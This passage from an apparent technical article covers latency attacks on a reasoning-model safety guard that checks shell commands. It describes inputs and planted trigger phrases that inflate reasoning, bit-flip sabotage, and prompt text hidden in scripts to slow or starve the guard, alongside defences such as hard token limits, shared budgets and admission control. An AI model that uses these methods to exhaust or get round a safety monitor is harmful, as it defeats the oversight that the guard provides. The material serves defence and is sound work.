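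However, the results don't rule out detection, because the tests used a general-purpose judge and covered only one target model. The same detectors flagged every input from two older attacks, one with very long prompts and one with gibberish. A better detector could also stop an attack before it reaches the token limit. With a limit of 5,200 tokens, every successful attack on the guard still takes 59 seconds of processing, but a detector that recognised it after 2,000 tokens would end the run after about 22 seconds.

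Three commercial or open guardrails failed to flag Kumar and colleagues' attack, and defences that alter the retrieved text had mixed results. Rewriting the text with another model removed the extra reasoning in one version of the attack but left reasoning 1.5 times as long as usual in a version tailored to the document. Using a model to filter out irrelevant text stopped the tailored version but cut accuracy by about half. Altering the text suits a guard even less well, because a guard has to check the exact command that will run. If another model rewrites a shell command first, the guard may approve something different from what the agent executes.

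### What a tester should record

A report that "the longest run found was 6,000 tokens" means little unless readers know how thorough the search was, since it could describe ten attempts by hand or a week of automated search. The tester should record how many inputs the search tried, where it started, how many tokens it used, and what access it had to the model. Gu and colleagues also recommend counting failed attempts and separating the one-time effort of developing an attack from the effort of each use, which may be tiny even if the attack took a week to find.

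Searching gets slower as it succeeds, because inputs that cause longer reasoning take longer to run. When Liu, Wang and colleagues timed seven prompts of increasing strength on a 32-billion-parameter model, the time per prompt rose from 23 to 191 seconds. If every run of the hypothetical guard reached 8,192 tokens, 900 runs would take about 24 hours on one processor. A tester with a fixed amount of time should therefore report the number of runs completed as well as the hours spent.

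The record should state how many runs the test limit stopped. As in ordinary tests, the test limit should be higher than the one used in operation, because the search can't rank inputs whose runs all reach the test limit. The tester should then count how often each input's runs exceed the operational limit.

The search should also cover inputs found on other models, since an attacker may search unobserved on a copy of the guard or a similar model. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes inputs that made reasoning three to nine times as long on the small open models they were developed on, and also increased computation in o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, documents developed against o1 multiplied DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 12, slightly more than documents developed against DeepSeek-R1 itself. Documents developed against o1-mini multiplied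 o1's reasoning by only 2.9, compared with 18.1 for documents developed against o1. A guard that resists inputs from one other model may therefore still be vulnerable to inputs from another.

For the invented guard, a useful record might read: "We tried 900 inputs, starting from 30 ordinary commands, with a test limit of 32,768 tokens, which stopped 14 runs. The worst input caused more than 5,200 tokens of reasoning in 17 of 20 fresh runs. Of 50 hostile inputs found on two other models, six did so at least once. None of the last 400 attempts produced longer reasoning."

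### When more searching finds nothing longer

The last sentence of that record describes a plateau. Wang, Cao and colleagues found one when they varied the size of the population and the number of generations. The longest runs, in tokens, were:

| Population | 5 generations | 10 generations | 20 generations | 30 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,893 | 8,578 | 10,578 | 11,301 |
| 10 | 7,490 | 8,105 | 8,707 | 9,793 |
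| 20 | 9,526 | 7,720 | 8,888 | 9,796 |
| 30 | 8,104 | 9,221 | 9,328 | 9,624 |

They conclude that a modest search finds highly effective inputs and that searching further gains little. This helps a tester decide when to stop. But the longest run in the table comes from the smallest population. Over 30 generations, a population of 30 involves about six times as many candidates as a population of five, yet its longest run was 1,677 tokens shorter. At this scale, luck and the choice of starting problems evidently matter as much as effort.

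A plateau in the longest run found can reflect the limits of the search as well as those of the model. A genetic algorithm can reach only inputs that its starting population and permitted changes can produce, and it may settle on a group of inputs that small changes can't improve. When Wang, Cao and colleagues scored inputs by length alone on MATH, the longest run they found was 14,132 tokens. Adding a second feature of the output to the score raised this to 32,019. On the easier GSM8K problems, the same mixture did worse than length alone, so a tester can't just adopt the best scoring rule from another test.

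Inputs developed on a different model can also cause longer reasoning than those found by searching on the target model directly. The direct search on DeepSeek-R1 found a run of 12,206 tokens on MATH, but inputs that the team had developed on the smaller Qwen3-14B made DeepSeek-R1 write up to 25,695. The direct search ran for only five generations, so it may not have reached its plateau. Even so, a tester who treated its result as the maximum would have underestimated the worst case by more than a factor of two.

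When a search stops finding longer runs, the counting rules for ordinary test runs can bound how likely the same search method is to find one. If a tester repeats a whole search ten times with independent random starts, the chance that an eleventh search finds a longer run than all ten is at most 1 in 11. If none of 3,000 independent attempts by a fixed procedure beats a record set beforehand, the tester can be 95% confident that the procedure beats it in at most 0.1% of attempts. Neither figure applies to an attacker who uses a different procedure.

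The trigger phrase in *BadThink* is an extreme case. A search that improves its inputs step by step relies on signs of progress, such as slightly longer reasoning, and there may be none if the model responds only to the complete phrase. The longest run found could stay the same for months, while the person who planted the phrase could produce a far longer one on the first attempt.

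## Setting and enforcing the limit

A token limit stops every run at the same count, so it works even against a planted trigger phrase that no search has found. Operators can also shorten reasoning through training or instructions in the prompt, but these only make long runs less common. Gu and colleagues rank the controls by what they guarantee:

| Control | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforced while the model runs | Token limit | A maximum chosen by the operator |
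| Stopping rule calibrated on test data | Conformal Thinking | A statistical bound on errors, under stated assumptions |
| Training for shorter reasoning | CoT-Valve | None, only a reduction observed in tests |
| Instruction in the prompt | A stated token budget | None |

### A limit in the decode loop

The software that runs the model counts the generated tokens after every decode step and ends the run when the count reaches the limit.

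This check doesn't depend on the prompt, the random draws or the model's weights, so it works even on a sabotaged model. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that flips one to four bits of a model's stored weights so that it keeps generating until an external limit stops it.

The guarantee holds only if the software counts tokens correctly, including those in reasoning that users never see. Speculative decoding can add several tokens in one round, so the software has to discard any that go past the limit. The check also has to run on the server, because if the agent merely stops waiting after 60 seconds, the server may keep generating text.

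Testing the limit is much easier than searching for the worst input. A tester can set the limit to 50 tokens, ask for a long essay and confirm that the run stops at 50. Any request that would run past 50 tokens triggers the same code as the worst attack. On a rented model, the operator can also check the token count the provider reports for each call against the limit.

### Work entering a stage and results leaving it

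Gu and colleagues distinguish limiting the work that enters a processing stage from limiting the results that leave it. Limiting the results reduces the work done in that stage only if the stage can stop as soon as it reaches the limit.

One example is an object detector, a program that finds cars and people in camera images. It proposes many overlapping boxes and then removes the duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. Under attack, 152 to 300 boxes remained after this step. Limiting the output to 10 boxes reduced the number to between 6 and 8, but the software applied the limit after removing duplicates. The limit protected later stages, but the test did not show that it saved time in the stage under attack.

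Each generated token takes one decode step, so a limit on generated tokens limits the work of decoding as well as the length of the output. It doesn't limit the work of prefill, which depends on the length of the input.

Suppose the invented guard had a limit of 5,000 generated tokens but no input limit, and an attacker submitted a 100,000-token script. Prefill would take about 10 seconds even if its time grew only in proportion to the input. Each decode step would take at least 30 milliseconds instead of about 11, because it would have to read a much larger cache. A full-length run would take about 163 seconds while staying within the token limit. The guard therefore also needs its 4,000-token input limit. The software should reject a longer input before prefill rather than trim it, because trimming might remove the harmful part of the command.

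It is a mistake to limit only the length of a guard model's visible verdict, because the model may generate thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before a verdict of at most 10 tokens.

### Ending the reasoning and asking for a verdict

Under a plain token limit, a model can run out of tokens before it writes any answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with reasoning switched on and a total limit of 256 tokens. Every run hit the limit, and on average the model used all 256 tokens on reasoning and none on the answer.

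Budget forcing avoids this by limiting the reasoning separately. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *s1* (2025) as a simple way to control how long a model reasons. Reasoning models write a special marker between their reasoning and their answer. When the reasoning passes the desired length, the software appends this marker itself, and the model moves on to its answer (*Continually self-improving AI*, 2026).

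The answer still needs a limit of its own, because the model might continue to reason after the marker. If the reasoning can take at most *R* tokens, the inserted text *m* and the answer *A*, then for every input and seed

*L* ≤ *R* + *m* + *A*.

For the hypothetical guard, the operator might allow 4,800 tokens of reasoning and reserve 200 for the marker and the verdict. The software could also restrict the first token after the marker to "allow", "block" or "review". The guard would then always return a verdict within the limit, although a forced verdict may be wrong.

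The same technique can lengthen reasoning. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software appends "Wait", and the model continues. This raised the s1 model's score on a set of competition problems from 50% to 57%. If a guard uses this method, the extra reasoning has to count towards the same limit.

Budget forcing requires control of the decode loop. An operator who runs an open model has this control, but one who rents a model usually doesn't, because the provider runs the loop and hides the reasoning.

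### Stopping rules with a statistical guarantee

A fixed limit gives every request the same maximum, though many need far less. Several methods therefore monitor the model's provisional answer and end the reasoning when that answer looks final. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes rules based on the model's confidence in its answer and others based on whether the answer stays the same across repeated queries.

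Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, calibrate such a rule so that it meets a chosen error rate. At the end of each paragraph of reasoning, the software inserts a request for the final answer and uses the model's response to calculate a confidence score *s*ₜ. The reasoning stops at the first step where

*s*ₜ ≥ λ₊ or *s*ₜ ≤ λ₋(*t*).

The upper threshold, λ₊, stops runs in which the model is already confident. The lower threshold, λ₋, stops runs that are making too little progress, and it rises as the model uses more tokens:

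λ₋(*t*) = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / [1 + exp(−*c*(ω − *sB*))].

Here ω is the number of tokens used so far and *B* is the total budget. The required confidence rises from about *l* to about *u* and is halfway between them after *sB* tokens, and *c* sets how steeply it rises. For a budget of 5,000 tokens, with *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.002, a run needs a confidence of about 0.04 to continue past 1,000 tokens, 0.45 to continue past 2,500 and 0.86 to continue past 4,000.

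To choose the thresholds, the operator needs validation problems with known answers. For each candidate threshold, the method calculates the error rate on these problems and adds a correction for the small size of the sample. Among the candidates whose corrected rate is at most the target ε, it picks the one that wastes the fewest tokens. If *R*(λ) is the true error rate with threshold λ, the guarantee is

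P(*R*(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability refers to the random choice of validation problems and δ is the accepted chance of failure.

In tests with Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, Wang, Suresh and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on 50 problems and measured errors on the rest, repeating this for 40 random splits. The error rate consistently stayed below the target. Without the correction, it exceeded the target in many splits.

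However, the guarantee covers errors and does not limit the number of tokens used. When three-quarters of the test problems were too hard for the model, a rule with only the upper threshold saved little, because in many runs the model never became confident and continued to the maximum budget. The lower threshold ended many of these runs sooner, but it is not guaranteed to end any particular run. The software still needs a hard limit, and the provisional answers should count towards it because they also take computation.

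The guarantee also assumes that future requests resemble the validation problems. In one test, the validation problems needed shorter reasoning than the test problems, and the method controlled errors from the lower threshold less well. Attackers create this mismatch deliberately in latency attacks. The method also assumes that the error rate only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The tests covered only mathematics and science questions, so an operator would have to establish that the method works for judging shell commands.

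*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* uses a simpler baseline policy, a fixed token budget set to meet a target for the risk of error. This policy gives a guard both a hard token limit and a statistical bound on errors. *Tail-CRC*, the method in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), also starts from a hard budget. It decides separately whether to release a completed answer, using the probabilities of the answer's tokens, to control how often it submits a wrong one.

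### Training and prompting for shorter reasoning

CoT-Valve, one of the methods in the survey by Gu and colleagues, adds a small set of weights to a model, whose strength can be changed to make the reasoning longer or shorter. On school mathematics problems, CoT-Valve reduced the average reasoning length from 741 to 225 tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 0.2%.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead train a model to follow a length stated in its prompt, rewarding it for correct answers and for keeping to the requested length. The model controlled length better than s1. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) applies the same rewards to a larger range of budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Its training rewarded matching the requested length for about 300 steps, then treated that length as a maximum for about 100 more.

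Training of this kind can greatly reduce the compute used for ordinary requests, but Gu and colleagues point out that a learned reduction does not guarantee a maximum under attack. A hostile prompt may be unlike anything in the training data. If the model also takes its budget from the prompt, an attacker who can add text to the prompt might request a larger budget.

Asking an ordinary reasoning model to be brief is less reliable still. Verma asked two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning within a stated number of tokens and ran each test with five seeds. The average lengths were:

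| Requested limit | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

The models wrote less when the requested limit was lower, but Qwen3-8B still exceeded a limit of 256 tokens on 82.5% of problems. It exceeded even a limit of 1,024 tokens, well above the average length, on 15.7%.

Instructions can also come from an attacker. *Steering thinking*, part of Anthropic's Claude documentation, explains that adding "Please think hard before responding" to a user's message encourages the model to reason. An attacker might have a similar effect on a guard by putting the same sentence in a comment in a script the guard reviews.

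### Which provider settings are hard limits

The major providers offer both kinds of control, and the names don't always make clear which is which. Their documentation in late 2026 supports this classification:

| Company | Setting | Type | Treatment of hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `max_tokens` | Hard limit per request | Counts towards the limit |
| Anthropic | Effort | Guidance | Influences its length |
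| Anthropic | Task budget | Advisory budget for a whole agent turn | Counts towards the budget |
| OpenAI | `max_output_tokens` | Hard limit per response | Counts towards the limit |
| OpenAI | Reasoning effort | Guidance | Influences its length |
| Google | Total output limit | Hard limit per response | Counts towards the limit |
| Google | Thinking level | Guidance | Influences its length |
| Google | Thinking budget (Gemini 2.5) | Soft limit | Is the quantity the budget targets |

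Anthropic states that Claude never generates past `max_tokens`, which covers the reasoning and the answer together. The effort setting changes how much of that allowance goes to reasoning but does not guarantee a specific number of tokens. Older Claude models also had a thinking budget. *Extended thinking*, a page in Amazon's AWS documentation, describes this budget as a target, not a strict limit. Claude Sonnet 5 rejects this setting, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*.

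OpenAI's token limit covers reasoning, visible output and formatting tokens that users don't see. If a response reaches the limit, OpenAI marks it as incomplete, and the operator may pay for the reasoning without receiving an answer. Operators can't always turn reasoning off, since GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set its reasoning effort to "none".

Google's current models use thinking levels. Google Cloud's *Thinking* lists low, medium and high for Gemini 4 Argon, and calls the token budget for Gemini 2.5 a soft limit. Google's developer guide warns that the model may exceed this budget. It also says levels and budgets apply to the full reasoning, not to the summary that users can read. On models that offer a "minimal" level, choosing it does not guarantee that reasoning is off.

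The full reasoning and the answer both count toward Gemini's total output limit, according to Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 65,535 tokens on reasoning and stopped at the limit without giving an answer.

An operator who rents a guard from any of these companies can therefore enforce a maximum per call, but no setting in the table reserves part of it for the verdict. Lowering the effort or thinking level makes it more likely that enough remains, but the operator still has to handle empty responses.

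### Why limits on single calls don't limit the total

Suppose the invented guard gains tools and makes up to three attempts at a verdict. Each attempt has four parallel branches, each branch can take 10 tool steps, and each step can generate 5,000 tokens. The total for one verdict can reach

3 × 4 × 10 × 5,000 = 600,000 tokens.

Every call stays within its limit, but even with the four branches running in parallel, the three attempts require 150,000 sequential decode steps. At 10 milliseconds per step, they take at least 25 minutes.

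Input tokens add up faster. If each step reprocesses the original 4,000 tokens and everything the branch has generated so far, a branch processes 265,000 input tokens over 10 steps. The 12 branches in the three attempts process 3.18 million, not counting tool results.

Gu and colleagues describe a system that became slow even though a limit on one of its stages worked. The system tracks objects on camera, and a defence limited how many objects it had to match between images. Under attack, an earlier step that this limit didn't cover took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. They conclude that limits on separate stages don't guarantee anything about the whole system unless something tracks the total.

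For the guard, a shared counter can keep that total. The operator sets a budget *B* for the verdict, and every call has to reserve tokens from it:

1. Before a call starts, the software calculates the most tokens it could use, which is its input plus its output limit.
2. If the tokens already spent, the tokens reserved by other calls and this new amount add up to more than *B*, the call can't start. The software can give it a lower limit or move on to the final verdict.
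3. Otherwise, the software adds the new amount to the reserved total.
4. When the call ends, the software cancels the reservation and adds the tokens it actually used to the spent total.

No call can use more than it reserved, so

tokens spent + tokens reserved ≤ *B*

at all times, whatever the number of retries and branches. The BOSS system described earlier makes a similar check before each call.

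The system must check the budget and reserve tokens in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two branches could both check the budget when 6,000 tokens remain, and each start a call that uses 5,000. If a call crashes without reporting its use, the counter should treat the whole reservation as spent.

When a branch finishes, the tokens it reserved but didn't use return to the budget. Suppose the budget is 30,000 tokens, counting only generated tokens for simplicity, and four branches reserve 5,000 each, which leaves 10,000. If they finish after 800, 1,200, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, they have used 9,000, and 21,000 are available for the next steps. The operator should reserve enough for the final verdict before any branch starts.

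All calls need to share one deadline as well as a token budget, because tools can be slow without using tokens.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a provider's version of a shared counter. The model receives a running countdown of the tokens left for a whole agent turn, which can include many requests. The countdown helps the model finish its work in an orderly way, but Anthropic calls it a soft hint that the model may exceed. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, four times what the hypothetical guard can generate before its deadline. The budget counts repeated input only once, so it doesn't measure how much text the client sends. An operator who needs a hard limit on total tokens has to keep the counter in their own software.

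### Choosing the number

The deadline sets the highest usable limit, and the lengths of ordinary runs set the lowest. For a guard that makes a single call, the operator can choose the limit as follows:

1. Calculate from the deadline how many tokens the guard can generate, with a margin for slow steps. For the invented guard, the earlier calculation gave 5,000.
2. Subtract a reserve for the final answer. With 200 tokens for the marker and the verdict, 4,800 remain for reasoning.
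3. Run the guard on ordinary requests with a much higher limit, and count how many runs need more reasoning than each candidate limit allows.
4. Choose a limit that meets the deadline and cuts short an acceptable share of ordinary checks.

Suppose 10,000 test runs on independently drawn requests give these results:

| Total limit | Allowed for reasoning | Runs cut short | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time for a full-length run |
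|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 240 | 2.7% | 22.4 s |
| 4,000 | 3,800 | 31 | 0.42% | 45.2 s |
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 12 | 0.19% | 56.9 s |
| 6,000 | 5,800 | 7 | 0.13% | 68.8 s |

An operator who accepts a rate of 0.2% can set the limit at 5,000 tokens. One who accepts 0.5% should consider 4,000, which leaves more time for delays and reduces the compute an attacker can consume with each request. One who accepts only 0.15% can't use any of these limits, because 6,000 tokens would miss the deadline. That operator needs faster hardware, a longer deadline or a model that reasons more briefly.

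A small change to the limit can matter a lot if many runs end near it. In another of Verma's tests, without long reasoning, a limit of 256 tokens cut short 59.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems. A limit of 512 cut short 3.0%, and a limit of 1,024 cut short 0.2%. Verma advises choosing the limit on a separate sample of tasks for each model and reasoning mode instead of relying on a default.

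Providers suggest starting values for other purposes. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when first experimenting with its reasoning models, so that the models have room to finish. A run of that length would take about five and a half minutes on the invented guard's hardware. Anthropic suggests starting a task budget at the 99th percentile of measured use. This is reasonable for a task budget, which is advice that the model can exceed, but a hard limit at that level would cut short about 10,000 of a guard's million daily checks.

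### What to measure again after a change

The token guarantee still holds after a change to the model or sampler, as long as the software counts every token and enforces the same limit. The change may affect the share of ordinary checks that the limit cuts short and the time a full-length run takes.

| Change | Is the per-call token limit still guaranteed? | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or fine-tuning | Yes | Cut-off rate, time per token, number of input tokens |
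| Temperature, other sampler settings or reasoning effort | Yes | Cut-off rate |
| New hardware | Yes | Time per token, then cut-off rate |
| New serving software or provider | Only after testing the limit again | Everything |
| Speculative decoding | Yes, if the software discards tokens past the limit | Time, including when the model rejects most drafts |
| More retries, branches or tools | Yes, but the total may grow | Total tokens and total time |

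Changes to hardware and serving software affect the cut-off rate because they can change the text a model generates. Verma changed only the attention backend, the part of the serving software that computes attention, and the generated text differed on 39 to 55% of prompts. Verma also cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, in which the success rate of attacks on a model's safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between serving programs running the same weights. An operator who changes the serving program should therefore retest the guard's verdicts as well as its speed.

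Changing models can also turn reasoning on by default, as happens with Claude Sonnet 5. AWS therefore advises customers who previously ran Claude without reasoning to reconsider `max_tokens`. The old limit still applies, but it may cut off many more checks.

Statistical stopping rules must be recalibrated after any change that affects the model's confidence or the mix of requests, because their guarantee holds only if neither has changed since the validation test. With a token limit, if only the requests change, only the cut-off rate has to be measured again.

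## Meeting deadlines when requests share hardware

With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the hypothetical guard returns its verdict within 57 seconds if it starts at once and has the processor to itself. A busy server does not guarantee either condition. If one processor handles requests one at a time and ten 60-second requests are ahead of a new check, the check waits 600 seconds before its prefill begins, even though every request stays within its limit.

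### Execution time and response time

Execution time is how long a request takes when it runs alone. Response time is the time from the request's arrival to its completion, so it also includes waiting and any slowdown from other requests. The guard's deadline applies to the response time.

Real-time engineers use separate steps to bound how long a request takes to run and how long it takes to finish, including time spent waiting for other requests. *A Survey of Probabilistic Schedulability Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems* (Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, 2019) calls the first step timing analysis and the second schedulability analysis. The second step needs a limit on how often requests arrive and a rule for which one runs next, and a token limit provides neither.

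Even a few long runs can greatly increase the wait. If requests arrive at random and one worker handles them in order, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait as

E[*W*] = λE[*S*²] / [2(1 − ρ)],

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, *S* is the execution time and ρ = λE[*S*] is the fraction of time the worker is busy. Suppose the invented guard receives one check every 10 seconds on average. Ordinary checks take 5.8 seconds, and hostile ones run to the 5,000-token limit.

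| Share of hostile checks | Worker's load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 4.0 s |
| 1% | 63% | 8.9 s |
| 5% | 84% | 58.9 s |
| 10% | 109% | Grows without limit |

At 5%, the average wait alone uses up almost the whole deadline.

### Continuous batching

Most servers process several requests together. *ELIS* (2025) explains that conventional batching starts a group of requests at once and waits for all of them to finish, while continuous batching lets new requests join as others run. Batching saves time because the processor reads the model's weights once per step for the whole batch, but each step also has to process the tokens of every request in the batch. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (2025) measured Llama models under heavy load and found that batches with the same total number of tokens took about the same time. A guard model's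 speed therefore depends on what else is in the batch.

The earlier time model for one request extends to a batch if each step reads the caches of all requests in the batch. The table assumes that the requests start together with 4,000 input tokens each, that their prefills run one after another, and that reading memory still takes longer than the arithmetic.

| Requests in the batch | Time for 5,000 tokens each | Largest token limit that meets 60 s |
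|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.9 s | 5,260 |
| 4 | 77.6 s | 3,950 |
| 8 | 105 s | 3,020 |
| 16 | 160 s | 2,050 |

Sixteen full-length checks run in one batch finish in 160 seconds, compared with about 910 seconds if they ran one after another, but all 16 miss their deadlines. The operator therefore has to limit the batch size as well as the number of tokens.

Each request that joins later adds further delay, because its prefill takes 0.4 seconds of processor time. Some schedulers divide prefill into chunks to spread this delay over several steps. Wu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Greedy Chunking*, predict how long each batch will take and adjust the chunks accordingly. Under heavy load, this reduced the rate of missed latency targets by 16 to 53%, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular request will be on time.

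### When the key-value cache fills up

Suppose the hypothetical guard's processor has 60 gigabytes of memory for cached data, and each token takes 0.4 megabytes. Thirty new checks fit, since their inputs take 48 gigabytes. But if they all reason at length, they fill the memory once each has generated 1,000 tokens.

The server then has to pause some of the requests (preemption). It can move a paused request's cache to slower memory, or delete it and recompute it later. *Queueing, Predictions, and Large Language Models* notes that these approaches affect performance differently. With either one, the time a check spends paused counts against its deadline. To avoid preemption, the operator can reserve enough memory for every check to reach its token limit. At 5,000 generated tokens, each check needs 3.6 gigabytes, so only 16 can run at once.

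Long runs also hold their memory for longer. A check that generates 500 tokens holds an average of 4,250 tokens in the cache for 500 steps, while one that generates 5,000 holds an average of 6,500 for 5,000 steps. The longer run generates ten times as many tokens but uses about 15 times as much cache, measured as average tokens held multiplied by steps. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that when the expected workload exceeds the cache's capacity, no scheduling algorithm can stop latency from growing without bound.

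*Fill and Squeeze*, by Gu and colleagues, studies hostile requests that put pressure on a server's scheduler and cache. The first token of a response took up to 20 to 280 times as long to arrive. In the configurations tested, which used continuous batching, this pressure had more effect than longer outputs alone.

Time to the first token matters most when someone is watching the reply appear. *JITServe* (2025) distinguishes requests of this kind from deadline-sensitive ones, where the complete response must arrive quickly. A guard's verdict is deadline-sensitive, but a late first token can still make it miss the deadline. If the invented guard's 0.4-second prefill grew to a wait 280 times as long, its first token would take 112 seconds to arrive.

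### More load without more requests

Attackers can also overload a server without sending extra requests. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a small image classifier on the user's device answers when it is confident and sends other images to a larger model in the cloud. Slightly altering the images made the small model less confident, which raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

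They then simulated the queue for the cloud model, using processing times measured on a graphics processor. Users made 50 requests per second in total, and the cloud model processed images one at a time, at up to about 36.5 per second. When half of the requests came from attackers, the P99 latency of ordinary users' cloud requests, the time within which 99% of them finished, rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. This was a 10.46-fold increase, although the attack only about doubled the average computation for an altered image. The rest came from queueing, because the cloud model's load rose from 63% to about 100% of its capacity.

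The factor depends on these conditions. With other arrival patterns it ranged from 2.26 to 12.8, mainly because latency without an attack varied. Under attack, P99 latency was always between 1.6 and 1.8 seconds. The simulated system held at most 64 requests, which take 1.75 seconds at 27.4 milliseconds each, and rejected any more. The simulation left out network delays.

A two-stage guard such as Anthropic's has a similar structure. Its fast filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, so an attacker who got every action flagged would trigger about 12 times as many reasoning-stage checks as an ordinary user taking the same number of actions. There is no reason to expect the 10.46 figure to apply to such a guard, but an operator who plans capacity from the usual share of flagged actions faces the same risk.

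### Admission control

Admission control limits which requests can enter the queue. If a server handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival, holds at most *m* of them and spends at most *s* seconds on each, no admitted request takes longer than *m* × *s* seconds. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the invented guard needs at most 22.4 seconds per check when it runs alone. A server that holds at most two checks, one running and one waiting, can therefore answer both within 45 seconds. This guarantee covers only admitted checks and depends on 22.4 seconds being a true maximum.

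Limits on each sender are less reliable. Suppose a sender can make a burst of *b* requests and then *r* more per second. Over *t* seconds, the server admits at most *b* + *rt* requests from that sender, but an attacker with *k* accounts can send *k* times as many. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested this and other defences in their simulation. With 25 hostile accounts, limits on each sender reduced P99 latency for authenticated users to 252 milliseconds. The results when the attackers spread the same load over 250 accounts were:

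| Defence | P99, authenticated users | P99, all ordinary users | Ordinary unauthenticated requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit on each sender | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Half the queue reserved for authenticated users | 886 ms | 878 ms | 1.9% |
| Priority for authenticated users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| All three | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
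| All three, plus a cap on all unauthenticated requests | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Prioritising requests protected authenticated users but made the overall P99 latency about three times as long as with no defence. The overall cap reduced it to 85 milliseconds, partly by rejecting more than half of ordinary unauthenticated requests. The latency figures exclude these rejected requests. According to the paper, its limits bound the number of requests admitted but do not guarantee latency. A guard's operator would also need the token limit.

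### Reserved capacity and separate pools

Reserving capacity for safety checks can give a bound on their response time. Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, tested this on a real server running vLLM. In each time window of *W* seconds, the system reserves places for *B* protected requests, which start before any others. The server runs at most *C* requests at once, and each takes at most *s* seconds. A protected request may first have to wait up to *s* seconds for a running request to finish. It and the other protected requests then run in groups of *C*, so

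response time ≤ *s*(1 + ⌈*B*/*C*⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The bound assumes that the server can keep up, which requires *Bs* ≤ *CW*, and that no more than *B* protected requests are ever waiting. Tsai has not proved the second condition, and a burst on either side of a window boundary could break it.

In 40 runs, none of the 2,880 protected requests missed its deadline. Without the reservation and priority, 86 to 94% did. The formula did not guarantee this result, because with *B* = 6, *C* = 4 and *s* = 0.66 seconds, the bound is 1.98 seconds, which exceeds the 1.82-second deadline. In another test, with *B* = 4, the bound was 1.32 seconds, below the deadline of 1.86. However, the 0.66 seconds was a measured ceiling for responses of about 16 tokens, not a proven maximum. Other requests could still slow the protected ones by sharing their batch, and a flood of them raised the typical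 processing time from 386 to 460 milliseconds.

The formula requires a much lower token limit for the invented guard. If *B* is no larger than *C*, the bound is 2*s*, so a full-length check must finish within 30 seconds in a full batch. The earlier calculation gives a limit of about 1,500 tokens for a batch of eight, if no later prefills slow the batch. The server can then reserve eight checks every 30 seconds. If 16 checks arrive together around a window boundary, the last may take 90 seconds.

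Priority without a reservation was less dependable in Tsai's tests. With vLLM's own priority setting, every protected request met a deadline of 1,284 milliseconds, but 15% missed a deadline of 1,100 milliseconds and 46% missed a deadline of 900. Protected requests could move to the front of the queue, but they still had to wait for a running request to finish.

Reserving capacity for a number of requests also fails if their sizes differ too much. When Tsai mixed short protected requests with very long ones, the long ones occupied the server and 39 to 51% of the short ones missed their deadlines. A low token limit for every check reduces this problem. Bursts are harder to handle. When arrival times came from a real, bursty trace, a third of protected requests exceeded the reservation, and the server rejected them.

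An operator can also give safety checks their own hardware. Ma and colleagues (2026) divided graphics processors into separate partitions and found that running several customers' models at once did not measurably increase P95 or P99 latency until the hardware reached capacity. These measurements are good evidence, though not a proof, that separate partitions reduce interference from other workloads.

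Safety checks in a separate pool can still compete with one another for hardware. Gu and colleagues describe an attack in which a single poisoned document could starve several agents that shared a guardrail. The pool therefore needs limits on how many checks each agent can submit, and enough capacity for all the agents together.

### Scheduling by predicted length

A scheduler can reduce the average wait by running the shortest requests first, but it has to predict which ones will be short. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* ranks requests by a score that penalises a heavy tail:

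score = average length + β × average length of the longest 10% of outputs.

The request with the lowest score runs first, and β rises from 0.1 to 0.5 as the queue grows. Suppose two requests both have a predicted average of 500 tokens, but the longest tenth of their outputs averages 1,000 tokens for the first request and 4,000 for the second. With β at 0.5, their scores are 1,000 and 2,500, so the first request runs before the second.

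This method reduced per-token latency by a factor of 2.31 compared with the best of three existing schedulers. It lowers average latency but doesn't bound the response time of any request, and it could delay the checks that need careful reasoning. To prevent endless waiting, the scheduler reduces a request's score by 10% for every 30 seconds it waits. In the example, the second request's score would still be 2,025 after 60 seconds, so new requests with a score of 1,000 would continue to overtake it, and its deadline would already have passed.

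### Response-time analysis

Engineers can calculate a maximum response time if they know each program's longest execution time and the minimum gap between its runs. Suppose a program takes at most *e* seconds, and more urgent programs can interrupt it. If urgent program *j* takes at most *e*ⱼ seconds and starts at least *T*ⱼ seconds apart, the longest response time *R* is the smallest solution of

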